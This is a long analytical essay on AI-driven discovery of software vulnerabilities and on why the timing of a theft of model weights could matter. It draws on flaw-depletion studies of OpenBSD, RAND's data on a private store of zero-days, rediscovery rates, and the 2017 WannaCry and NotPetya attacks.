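# When AI Finds Software Flaws Faster Than Defenders Patch Them, and Why the Date of a Model Theft Could Matter

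## The threshold, the stock of flaws and the thief's window

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is an error in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw to achieve some effect, such as reading files on a stranger's computer. In 2026 AI models began to find flaws by the thousand and to write exploits for some of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that whatever lets attackers find flaws quickly also lets defenders find and fix them first. But defenders have more work to do, because a fix has to reach every machine that runs the software.

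A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware. A developer that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do either with a copy that a thief runs. If the stolen model finds software flaws in bulk, the date of the theft could matter. Someone who steals it a year after it appears, rather than in the first month, may gain little if defenders have spent that year fixing the flaws it can find. The date hardly matters if ordinary software contains so many flaws that a year of fixing barely reduces the total.

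### The life of a flaw

How dangerous a flaw is to a given computer depends on who knows about it, and that changes as the flaw goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who can exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A programmer makes the error and the software ships with it | Nobody yet |
| Found | Someone notices the error | The finder, and anyone else who finds it independently |
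| Reported | The finder tells the vendor or the maintainers | The same people, plus anyone who sees the report |
| Fixed | The maintainers write and test a correction | The same people and, if the source code is public, anyone watching it change |
| Fix published | Users can download the correction | Anyone able to work out from the fix what was wrong |
| Fix installed | An administrator updates a particular system | Nobody, on that system |

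A flaw is a zero-day until somebody publishes a fix. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) traces the name to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw, but its definition covers any flaw without a public fix, even one the vendor has known about for weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the term more narrowly, for flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was public, so its counts leave out zero-days that were never used or whose use went undetected.

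Someone who finds a zero-day can report it to the vendor, or keep it secret and use it or sell it for attack. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) pointed out that keeping a flaw secret does not guarantee that no one else will find it, which is usually called rediscovery. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

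Publishing a fix turns a zero-day into a known unpatched flaw, or n-day, on every machine that has not yet installed it. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and work back to the original error. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the fix "a roadmap to the bug". Vendors cannot really avoid this, because a fix sent to millions of customers also reaches the attackers among them.

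Reasoning back from a fix to the flaw used to take skill and time, which protected people. Of 25 known unpatched flaws that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave its most capable model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, a set of recent fixes to the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The model produced its first working exploit in just under an hour. The researchers ran the engine without the rest of the browser, and a real attack also involves finding targets and evading detection, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could get from fix to break-in in an hour. But developing exploits this quickly does remove most of the delay that defenders had been relying on.

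Fixes spread more slowly. The deployment lag is the time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given system. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues place this at the fast end of current practice. The median organisation took 43 days to finish installing fixes, up from 32, according to 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report figures cited in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. Open-source software has a further gap because the corrected code is public before users can install it. For the Firefox fixes, the median gap was 19 days. Some machines never get the fix. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* mentions internet-connected devices with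 no security team, some of which nobody can update even in principle.

### The discovery threshold

The discovery rate is the number of real flaws that people and machines find per unit of time. Repair capacity is the number of flaws that maintainers can confirm and ship fixes for in the same time. The discovery threshold is the point at which AI-driven discovery exceeds repair capacity across widely used software.

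Suppose the maintainers of a group of programs can fix 80 flaws a week. If finders report 50 a week, the maintainers keep up, and each flaw stays open only as long as it takes to fix. If a new model raises the number of reports to 500 a week, the backlog grows by 420 a week and reaches 4,200 unfixed flaws after ten weeks. Meanwhile, anyone else with the same model can look for those flaws.

This is a much stronger condition than having a model that can find some flaws. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* dates the first known zero-day found by an AI model to 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe Big Sleep, a Google system that found a serious memory flaw in a widely used database engine. They also describe a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, along with some they had not planted. Maintainers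 can deal with such flaws as they are reported.

People also confuse the threshold with the formal cyber risk levels that AI developers assign to their own models. Those levels measure what a model can do, while the threshold compares two rates, one of which is how fast maintainers patch flaws. If ten thousand competent volunteers joined open-source projects tomorrow, the threshold would move, but no model's risk level would change.

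A security practitioner's column, SC Media's *AI ‘solved’ the wrong half of the vulnerability management lifecycle*, objects to the whole picture. It argues that organisations fall behind in establishing which findings are real in their own systems and which ones an attacker could reach, and that finding flaws was never the hard part. It also argues that the industry is wrong to treat a rise in findings as a rise in risk. The column compares the more than 40,000 flaws publicly catalogued last year with the roughly 1,300 that the US government's cybersecurity agency has confirmed as exploited since 2021. A newspaper editorial, Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, makes a similar point using Google's figures, which show that monthly disclosures roughly doubled over the first half of 2026 and that attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws.

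The objection is right that false alarms would inflate the discovery rate and put the threshold in the wrong place, and that the work of confirming findings should count as part of repair capacity. It is less reassuring about a thief. A thief can ignore everything except the flaws for which the model produces a working exploit, while a defender has to sort through the whole queue because any item might matter. The low share of exploited flaws also comes from a period when, as far as anyone knows, few attackers had a model of this class.

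### The argument for an early theft being worse

The stock of flaws is the set of all exploitable flaws present in deployed software at a given time, whether or not anyone has found them. Depletion is a lasting fall in that stock, which happens when defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones. With those two terms the argument goes like this:

1. The model finds flaws in bulk in software that many people use, and can turn a fair share of them into exploits. The work that Anthropic and Mozilla did on Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview tests this.
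2. Defenders who have the same model still need time to confirm, fix, ship and install. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to the model, tests the confirming and fixing. The exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, which attackers turned on unpatched machines in 2017, test the installing.
3. Repair shrinks the stock of flaws. Studies of the operating system OpenBSD test this for the years before AI, and the record of the Linux kernel tests it now.
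4. So a thief who copies the model early finds more usable flaws than one who copies it late. The flaws in the web programming language PHP that became public in October 2026 test this conclusion on the smallest scale, with one head start on one piece of software.

The thief's window is the period in which a thief can use the stolen model to find exploitable flaws that defenders have not yet patched. For any given date of theft, estimates of how long the window lasts and how much the thief could do in it depend on the numbers used in the calculation.

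Premise 2 complicates the conclusion, because defenders working through their queue publish fixes in bulk, and each fix reveals a flaw that the thief would otherwise have to search for. Publication adds nothing to the stock of flaws, and a thief who had already found everything within the model's reach would learn nothing new from it. But few thieves would have the computing power to search everything. A thief with a modest budget might do about as well by reading fixes a few months after the model's release as by searching in the first week. Fixes reliably hurt the thief only once they are installed.

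Even if all three premises hold, the theft may help the thief less than it seems to. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes RAND's judgement that any serious attacker can already get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. The stolen model would only give such an attacker more of them. The thief's advantage also ends once an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, matches the stolen one. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reads a June warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that no one can now restrict these capabilities to benign users.

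### Sparse and dense flaws

Premise 3 has been in dispute for two decades. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, asked whether looking for flaws is worth the effort, and Schneier argued in 2014 that the answer depends on how many there are. Flaws are sparse if searching can find nearly all of them, and dense if removing the ones found barely changes how many remain. The security researcher Dan Geer (2015) wrote in *The Undiscovered* that removing one flaw from six is an improvement of about 15%, while removing one from six thousand has no detectable value.

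The difference matters more when two parties are searching. Suppose a defender and an attacker independently find 100 flaws each in the same software, and every flaw is equally easy to find. If the software contains 200 flaws, each flaw the attacker finds has a one-in-two chance of being on the defender's list, so the expected overlap is 50 flaws. If it contains 20,000, the chance falls to one in 200 and the expected overlap to 0.5.

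| | Pool of 200 flaws | Pool of 20,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that both find | 50 | 0.5 |
| Attacker's finds unknown to the defender | 50 | 99.5 |
| Flaws left once the defender has fixed its 100 | 100 | 19,900 |

The middle row shows the attacker's private supply of flaws. The same amount of work by the defender halves that supply in the small pool but removes only half a flaw, on average, in the large one. Rescorla reports a similar argument by Anderson that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, who needs only one, over the defender, who has to find them all.

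The date of a theft affects the figures in the bottom row. Suppose a thief's model finds half the flaws left in the small pool. The thief finds 100 flaws before any repair, 50 after one round of defensive searching and fixing, and 25 after a second. In the large pool, where the same effort finds one flaw in 200, the figures are 100, 99.5 and about 99, so a year's delay would barely reduce the number of flaws the thief finds.

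Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, so Geer proposed borrowing a method from wildlife biologists, who estimate the number of frogs in a pond by marking one catch and counting the marked frogs in the next. The estimate reverses the overlap calculation by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number that appear in both. A second method removes each catch and checks whether the next is smaller. Two equal searches that yield 100 flaws and then 50 point to an original pool of about 200, whereas a steady number of fixes year after year would suggest that flaws are dense. This method assumes the same effort in each search. A much better searcher arriving between the two counts can raise the second even as the stock falls, which is a serious problem for interpreting any trend that runs through 2026.

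The assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find is also false. Schneier said in 2014 that he thought flaws were plentiful but unevenly distributed, with some much easier to find than others. Suppose the pool of 20,000 contains 200 easy flaws and both searchers find only those, 100 each. The overlap is 50 again, and the biologist's formula gives an estimate of 200, missing the other 19,800. Rediscovery does seem to be common. Ozment (2005) found, from patch announcements and flaw reports, that people often rediscover a flaw within a fairly short time, and AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that two teams using different companies' models found the PHP flaws within days of each other. This is especially good news for defenders facing a thief who has stolen the model they use, because the thief should tend to find the same flaws they do. The stock that matters for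 that thief is the flaws the model can find, which could be sparse even where the whole stock is dense.

Flaws could also be sparse in one program and dense in another. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that enough searching can secure a particular project, such as the Chrome browser, but that the world's code is so large and changes so fast that new flaws outpace the fixes. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further and argues that any modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered flaws. Both claims are compatible with premise 3 if "the stock" means the flaws a given model can find in the programs that defenders have searched with it. On that narrower reading, an early theft is worse than a later one for browsers and major operating systems, but the date matters much less for a hospital's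 infusion pumps.

The narrower reading also ties the window to one model, and a stronger model may reach flaws that its predecessor could not. Writing for Google Cloud, deSouza (2026) describes a single transition in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. After a "critical window of risk", developers check code with AI before release, and attackers find it harder to exploit than ever. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, expect each release of this class to bring the world to "the edge of another precipice". In that case, each new model would give whoever steals it a new window. ChinaTalk's *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* notes in an aside that it is still unclear whether a 2027 version of Mythos could create exploits that the 2026 version would miss. If it could not, defenders who finish the present round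 of repairs will have permanently closed most of the window.

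## OpenBSD and a private store of zero-days: did flaws run out before AI?

Long before AI models could search code, researchers used records of past flaws to study whether years of fixing had left fewer to find. They reached different answers, mostly because they counted different things, and none could measure how much effort people had put into looking for flaws.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

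Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, put the sceptical case to a workshop in 2004 in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*. If the first person to find a flaw in a popular program reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn from the fix, and they break into machines whose owners haven't installed it. If the finder keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw and there are no break-ins. But an attacker might find it and use it in secret until somebody notices, after which the vendor publishes a fix and the same public round of break-ins follows.

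Write *A* for the cost of the secret break-ins, *B* for the cost of the public ones, and *p* for the probability that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Reporting lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

*p* × (*A* + *B*) > *B*

If secret use does a quarter as much damage as public use, *p* has to exceed 80%.

The size of *p* depends on the stock of flaws. If people find flaws in random order, the chance that anyone will find a particular one is the number they will ever find divided by the number present. In a program with a practically endless supply, that chance is close to zero, and each published fix gives attackers a flaw they would probably never have found themselves. If the stock instead shrinks slowly and someone would eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet still postpones the damage. Rescorla gave later damage less weight, as economists do. At a discount rate of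 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by an honest finder. He doubted that the difference was even 10%, since heavy use of a flaw tends to reveal it.

To test for depletion, he used the May 2003 version of ICAT, a public index of flaws maintained by the US standards agency NIST. If finders were using up the flaws in one version of a program, they should find fewer each quarter. He chose four versions that had few flaws in common: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), FreeBSD 4.0 (39) and Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51). Neither a straight line nor an exponential decay curve showed a significant decline for any of them, and the Windows data were so irregular that the exponential fit failed. He then grouped the flaws from all the programs in his sample by the year the flaws first shipped. Of the years 1997 to 2000,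 only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

Pooling everything produced a falling curve, with a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla treated this as the highest estimate of depletion the data could support, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have any five-year-old flaws. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, summarised the result as "little if any depletion", which is a stronger claim. A sample of 39 flaws over three years could easily hide a moderate decline.

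The dates were also rough. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest version that the index listed as affected. The index gave no usable version for about 15% of his data points. People who find flaws also often test only recent versions, which makes old flaws look new. He argued that this error would exaggerate depletion, so it could not explain why he found so little.

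Effort is a more serious problem. Friedrichs, a manager at the security firm Symantec, objected on a mailing list in 2004 that the data did not show how closely anyone had scrutinised each program. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was what he was trying to explain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, later found that in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Either change could have caused the other. If having more people leads to more flaws being found, the count could stay steady while the stock of flaws shrinks, because more people are searching.

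### Dating the flaws in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, which used a smaller and much cleaner data set. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority and kept a public record of every change to the source code. They reasoned that if fixing flaws made no visible difference even there, it was unlikely to make one in software whose developers cared less about security.

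They gathered the flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 from OpenBSD's own security page and four public databases, and dated each one by hand. They counted a flaw's life as ending when somebody first reported it or first tried to repair it, whichever came earlier. To find when it began, they traced the faulty code back through older versions of the source to the release where it first appeared, taking the earliest candidate when in doubt. This gave them 140 flaws across fifteen releases, from version 2.3 to 3.7.

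Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in version 3.7 had not changed since version 2.3, so the old code's share of the flaws almost exactly matched its share of the code. It wasn't noticeably worse than the new code.

Half of the flaws that people reported during the study took more than 2.6 years to surface, and the true median must be longer, because the calculation leaves out flaws that were still hidden in 2005. But reports slowed, from 58 flaws in the original code during the first half of the study to 28 during the second. Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven models from reliability engineering, which treat each report like a machine failure, and one passed their tests. They used it to estimate that reports came about every 20 days in 1998 and about every 42 days by late 2005, and that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in the original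 code, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

That last number is uncertain. Six of the seven models failed on the same data. Some of OpenBSD's software came from outside projects that shipped several fixes in one bundle, and Ozment and Schechter counted each bundle as a single flaw, which they say may exaggerate the trend towards depletion. Like Rescorla, they had no measure of effort. Freedom to Tinker gives a rule of thumb of one serious flaw per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code. By that rule, the ten million lines of version 2.3 would contain more than 3,000 flaws, while the model implies about 130. The rule should give too high a figure for OpenBSD, whose developers had audited their code thoroughly before that release. Still, its figure is about 25 times the model's, and the reports can't show how much of the gap consists of flaws that nobody had looked for.

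The decline also concerns only the original code. Developers kept adding and changing code throughout the study, and their changes brought new flaws. Adding up the counts for the first seven and the last seven of the fifteen releases gives this picture:

| Origin of the flaw | Reported or repaired under versions 2.3 to 2.9 | Reported or repaired under versions 3.1 to 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 55 | 29 |
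| Code added or changed later | 18 | 31 |
| All code | 73 | 60 |

Discoveries of flaws in the original code fell by almost half, but the total fell by less than a fifth. A thief can use flaws in both original and newer code, so the total better indicates what a thief would have found. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both programs became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Old code seems to improve as people work through its flaws, while new code adds more.

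### A private store of zero-days

Public records contain only the flaws that people chose to disclose. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained the records of a group, which they call BUSBY, that found flaws and kept many of them secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (the VEP is how US agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw) describes BUSBY as a private research group with members active in the grey and white markets. The grey market sells to governments. The collection held more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, and in March 2016 the public still did not know about more than half of them.

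On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after BUSBY's researchers found the flaw behind it, but a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that might predict a long life, such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was public. They found none, though they caution that their sample may have been too small to show any. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

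To estimate rediscovery, they measured the share of flaws in the store that other people had found and disclosed within a given interval. The median share was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Treating the whole fourteen years as a single interval raised it to 40%. Shorter intervals give lower shares because someone who frequently removes disclosed flaws from the store will find few of them each time.

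If flaws became public at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% would become public each year, more than twice the yearly figure of 5.76%. One possible reason for the gap is that 5.76% is a median. The standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median, and a few years with heavy losses would raise the average without moving the median. Someone holding 100 zero-days and losing 5.76% a year would have 74 left after five years. Even at 13.5% a year, they would have about 75 left after two years and 48 after five.

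### Why another count came out higher

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied rediscovery from the vendors' side, examining more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted how often two different parties had disclosed the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Ozment had earlier found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

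Herr and Schneier's first estimate was higher still. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported that they had found 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), they explained that many of the apparent duplicates in the Chrome data came from Google's automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw more than once. They also withdrew an estimate of how many of the US National Security Agency's flaws other people would rediscover, calling it a thought experiment at best.

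After these corrections the two rates still differ by a factor of about two, and they measure different events.

| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the sample | More than 200 for which one private group held exploits | More than 2,600 that people disclosed to vendors |
| Event counted | Someone outside the group finds the flaw and makes it public | A second party discloses the same flaw |
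| Typical timing | Anywhere from months to many years after the find | For Chrome and Android, mostly within a month of the first disclosure |
| Rate | 5.76% in a median year | 12.7% overall |

The people searching were also different. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could exploit, whereas many people who report flaws to vendors do it for rewards and concentrate on the same popular programs. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people in this trade look for different flaws than those who publish, and that they use different techniques, which matters because automatic testing often finds different flaws than reading code does.

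Both rates probably miss some rediscoveries. If an intelligence service found one of BUSBY's flaws and also kept it secret, the RAND data would not show it. Ablon said in a later talk that ideally researchers would compare several private collections, and that the results apply only to collections like BUSBY's. The vendors' records miss rediscoveries for a different reason. Once a fix is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the records don't count anyone who would have found it a year later.

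Neither rate is a good guide to a thief who searches with the defenders' own model, since the overlap could then be much larger.

### Geer's question

RAND gives two possible explanations for the low overlap in its data, that flaws are dense and that they are very hard to find. Both could be true. Dan Geer's question of whether flaws are sparse or dense matters because the right way to spend money on security depends on the answer.

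If flaws are sparse, finding and removing them is worthwhile. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Jonathan Spring quotes Geer as believing they were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market. The buyer would purchase every flaw on offer and report it to the vendor, leaving attackers fewer and fewer to buy or find. Scarcity would also weaken the case for keeping flaws secret for espionage, because with so few in total, an adversary would be fairly likely to find each one.

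If flaws are dense, buying them up has no lasting benefit. Spring would instead spend the money on installing fixes quickly and building systems that keep working after a break-in. He adds that a shortage of flaws for sale would raise their price until searching for more became worth some attacker's time again. Density also weakens the case against stockpiling because, as RAND points out, disclosing one flaw gives people only modest protection if another usually exists.

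The evidence from before AI does not settle whether software flaws were running out. People seem to have been slowly depleting the flaws in OpenBSD's original code. But BUSBY's store of zero-days would look much the same whether the world's software had many flaws or only a few well-hidden ones. Two much better searchers could tell the difference by checking how many of the same flaws they both found.

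### Can anyone calculate how many remain?

Spring argued in 2023 that no general method can list the flaws left in a program. He starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Spring reasons that a procedure that labels every state a program passes through as secure or vulnerable would have to determine whether the list of states ends. The list ends if and only if the program stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

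Spring argues that checking every state of a program is infeasible in practice, though computers' finite memory makes it possible in principle. He says the number of possible states for a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory is more than eight billion digits long, whereas cryptographers consider a search space safe once the number of possibilities reaches 78 digits. He also argues that a program with a network connection has, in effect, no limit on its input.

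The proof rules out a single procedure that works on every program. It does not show that any particular program has many flaws, or even one, so Spring's claim that there are always more to find goes beyond the mathematics. Engineers can prove that a specific program is free of a specific kind of flaw. Spring himself cites Microsoft's verified code for reading network messages in the Windows Virtual Switch, which eliminated many classes of flaw from that component. He is right that this leaves design errors, and that most software interacts with code that nobody has verified.

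The argument from the number of states is also weaker than it looks, because people can find flaws without checking each state individually. A missing length check may affect many memory states, but it is one mistake in one place, and a single correction can fix it for all of them.

Spring's objections to the biologist's mark-and-recapture method are more serious in practice. When automatic testing makes a program crash in two ways, it is often unclear whether the crashes come from one flaw or two, which makes the overlap between two searches hard to count. The standard calculation also assumes that the searches are independent, and he argues that the outputs of a program under test do not meet that condition.

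He leaves open the practical question of whether defenders can make finding another flaw cost an attacker more than the flaw is worth. Depletion in this economic sense would be enough to end the period in which a thief benefits from the stolen model, because the flaws remaining in a program hardly matter if the model would have to run for years to find the next one.

### A search of all the code

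None of these researchers could observe a search that covered nearly all the code at once. In OpenBSD, people reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years in about 21 million lines of old and new code, and nobody knows which lines anyone had read. Attention was uneven. The code added in version 2.4 had the highest density of reported flaws, 33 per million lines, and Ozment and Schechter suspect that its new encryption software had attracted extra scrutiny. So a flaw that went unreported for five years may have been hard to see, or it may have been in a file that no one had opened.

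Even careful human review missed many flaws. Rescorla mentions some in the remote-login program OpenSSH that came from the original source code and survived its developers' audits. Repeating a complete search with the same tool and effort, after the developers had fixed the first set of finds, would show directly how far the number of flaws that tool could find had fallen. Rescorla limited his argument to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and did not claim that it covered such a search. He allowed that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

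## The stolen NSA exploits of 2017

Whether software has few flaws or many, a fix protects a computer only once somebody installs it. In 2017 attackers used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. Both began after Microsoft had published a fix, so they give some idea of how much damage can result just from delays in installing fixes.

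### What the NSA held, and what it told Microsoft

The best known of the stolen exploits, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. It let an attacker run programs on another machine over a network. Three former NSA operators told The New York Times, in a 2019 report carried by the NZ Herald, that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the code. At first it crashed target computers so often that they called it EternalBluescreen. Former employees said that the agency kept the flaw secret for more than five years and never seriously considered telling Microsoft. These accounts are anonymous, but Michael Rogers, who ran the NSA at the time of the leak, has since said openly that the agency wrote the exploit. Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* dates the discovery to before 2014, which is consistent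 with the former employees' timeline.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016. It published samples of the NSA's tools, offered the full set to the highest bidder and released more over the following months, according to *Buckeye*, a report by the security firm Symantec. Once the NSA knew of the theft, it warned Microsoft. Security experts told Fortune (2017) that the warning came a month before the tools leaked. The warning must have come somewhat earlier, since Microsoft published its fix 31 days before the leak and needed time to write and test it.

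Microsoft has been less clear about the NSA's warning. On the day of the leak, it told reporters that only reporters had contacted it about the released materials, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017). That is hard to reconcile with a warning, unless Microsoft meant only contacts made after the release.

### Four dates

Microsoft published the fix in *MS17-010* (2017), a bulletin dated 14 March. *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, dates the publication of the tools to 14 April.

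| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the previous event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes the fix | | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins | 28 | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins | 46 | 105 |

Administrators who installed the March fix within a month closed the flaw before the public could download the exploit. If the NSA had not disclosed the flaw, EternalBlue would have been a zero-day when it leaked, and Microsoft would have had 28 days before WannaCry to write a fix and get it installed worldwide.

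### WannaCry and the health service

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks the files on a computer and demands payment to release them. It spread automatically from one Windows machine to the next. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises UK public spending.

In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). It locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected, but many shut down their systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494.

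The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the cost to the NHS at £92 million, with £19 million in lost care and £73 million in IT work. The department calls both figures approximate. Nobody had collected data on IT spending systematically, so the department estimated most of the IT figure from each organisation's size and how badly the attack had affected it.

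Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had Windows machines that were unpatched or no longer supported by Microsoft. Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until April 2017, mentioned both problems in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (2017), but the only version of Windows he named was XP, which was no longer supported. XP was the smaller problem in the NHS, where only about 5% of the equipment still ran it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March fix was available. On 17 March and again on 28 April, two weeks before the attack, NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had asked trusts to install it.

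If the median organisation took about 43 days to finish patching in 2017, as it does now, most would have been safe by day 59, when WannaCry struck and caught the slower ones. The NHS was slow for several reasons. NHS Digital could not order a trust to act on its alerts, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had done so. There were also many alerts. NHS Digital issued 39 between March and May, and after the attack NHS leaders asked every trust to confirm that it had carried out all of them. Trusts could not update some equipment, such as MRI scanners with Windows XP built in, although they could have disconnected it from the rest of the network.

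People can install fixes much faster in an emergency. By the evening of 14 May, two days after the attack began, 44% of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches, though some may have done so before the attack. The National Audit Office found that trusts could also have prevented infection by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly, whether or not they had installed the fix.

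The attack could easily have been larger. On the first evening a security researcher activated a kill switch, which stopped WannaCry from locking any more devices. Over the next four months the NHS identified another 92 organisations with systems that had tried to contact the kill-switch address. Some may have been investigating the attack, but others had probably been infected too late for WannaCry to lock their files.

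### NotPetya

Three days after WannaCry began, a strategist at the security firm Fortinet told Fortune that WannaCry was probably the worst that would come from the published tools. NotPetya began six weeks later and spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to some of the world's largest companies. The British and US governments blamed Russia. The White House said NotPetya had caused "billions of dollars in damage" across Europe, Asia and the Americas, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported.

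The commonly cited figure for total losses, more than $10 billion, is a rough estimate from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, the president's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed it to Wired, in a passage that Xanni (2018) reproduces. A list of losses at six large companies, available through the digital newsstand Zinio, starts with $870 million at the drug maker Merck and adds up to about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the total. Even these itemised losses are uncertain, since The New York Times gives $670 million for Merck.

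The security firm ESET said that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). ESET may have been counting infected computers; the figure probably isn't a share of the financial losses. If it were, losses outside Ukraine would total only $2 billion of the $10 billion, but the six companies, all headquartered outside Ukraine, lost more than that between them.

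Late patching explains less of the damage from NotPetya than from WannaCry. Ledgett wrote that NotPetya's main damage came from stolen credentials rather than from an exploit. A program that has collected an administrator's password can log in to other machines on the network even if they are fully patched. Ledgett had an interest in playing down the role of his former agency's exploit. But if he is right, the number of unpatched machines understates the number at risk, because an attacker who gets in through one unpatched machine can reach patched machines on the same network.

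The risk also lasted well beyond 2017. Two years later, hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked the fix, and The New York Times reported that Russian, Iranian and Chinese hackers had all used EternalBlue. A researcher at Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, expected attackers to keep using it "almost forever".

### Stealing exploits and stealing the means to find them

Microsoft checked the Shadow Brokers' April release almost immediately, and its *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) describes twelve exploits. Microsoft had already patched the flaws used by nine of them. It fixed four, including EternalBlue, in its March bulletin, and the other five at various times from before the release of Windows Vista to 2014. The remaining three exploits did not work on any version of Windows or the Exchange mail server that Microsoft still supported. So customers with supported,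 fully updated software were safe from all twelve on the day they were released.

A theft like this can yield only what the owner has kept. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don’t Blame NSA for WannaCry* argues that the NSA was using a small number of very useful flaws and that there is no evidence it was hoarding hundreds. In FedScoop's *Government not ‘sitting on hundreds of zero days,’ former NSA official says*, Ledgett said that the agency discloses about 90% of the flaws it finds. Outsiders can't check that figure or tell from it how many flaws make up the other 10%. The Shadow Brokers may also have held some tools back. Still, the NSA could work out what it had lost and tell Microsoft which flaws to fix.

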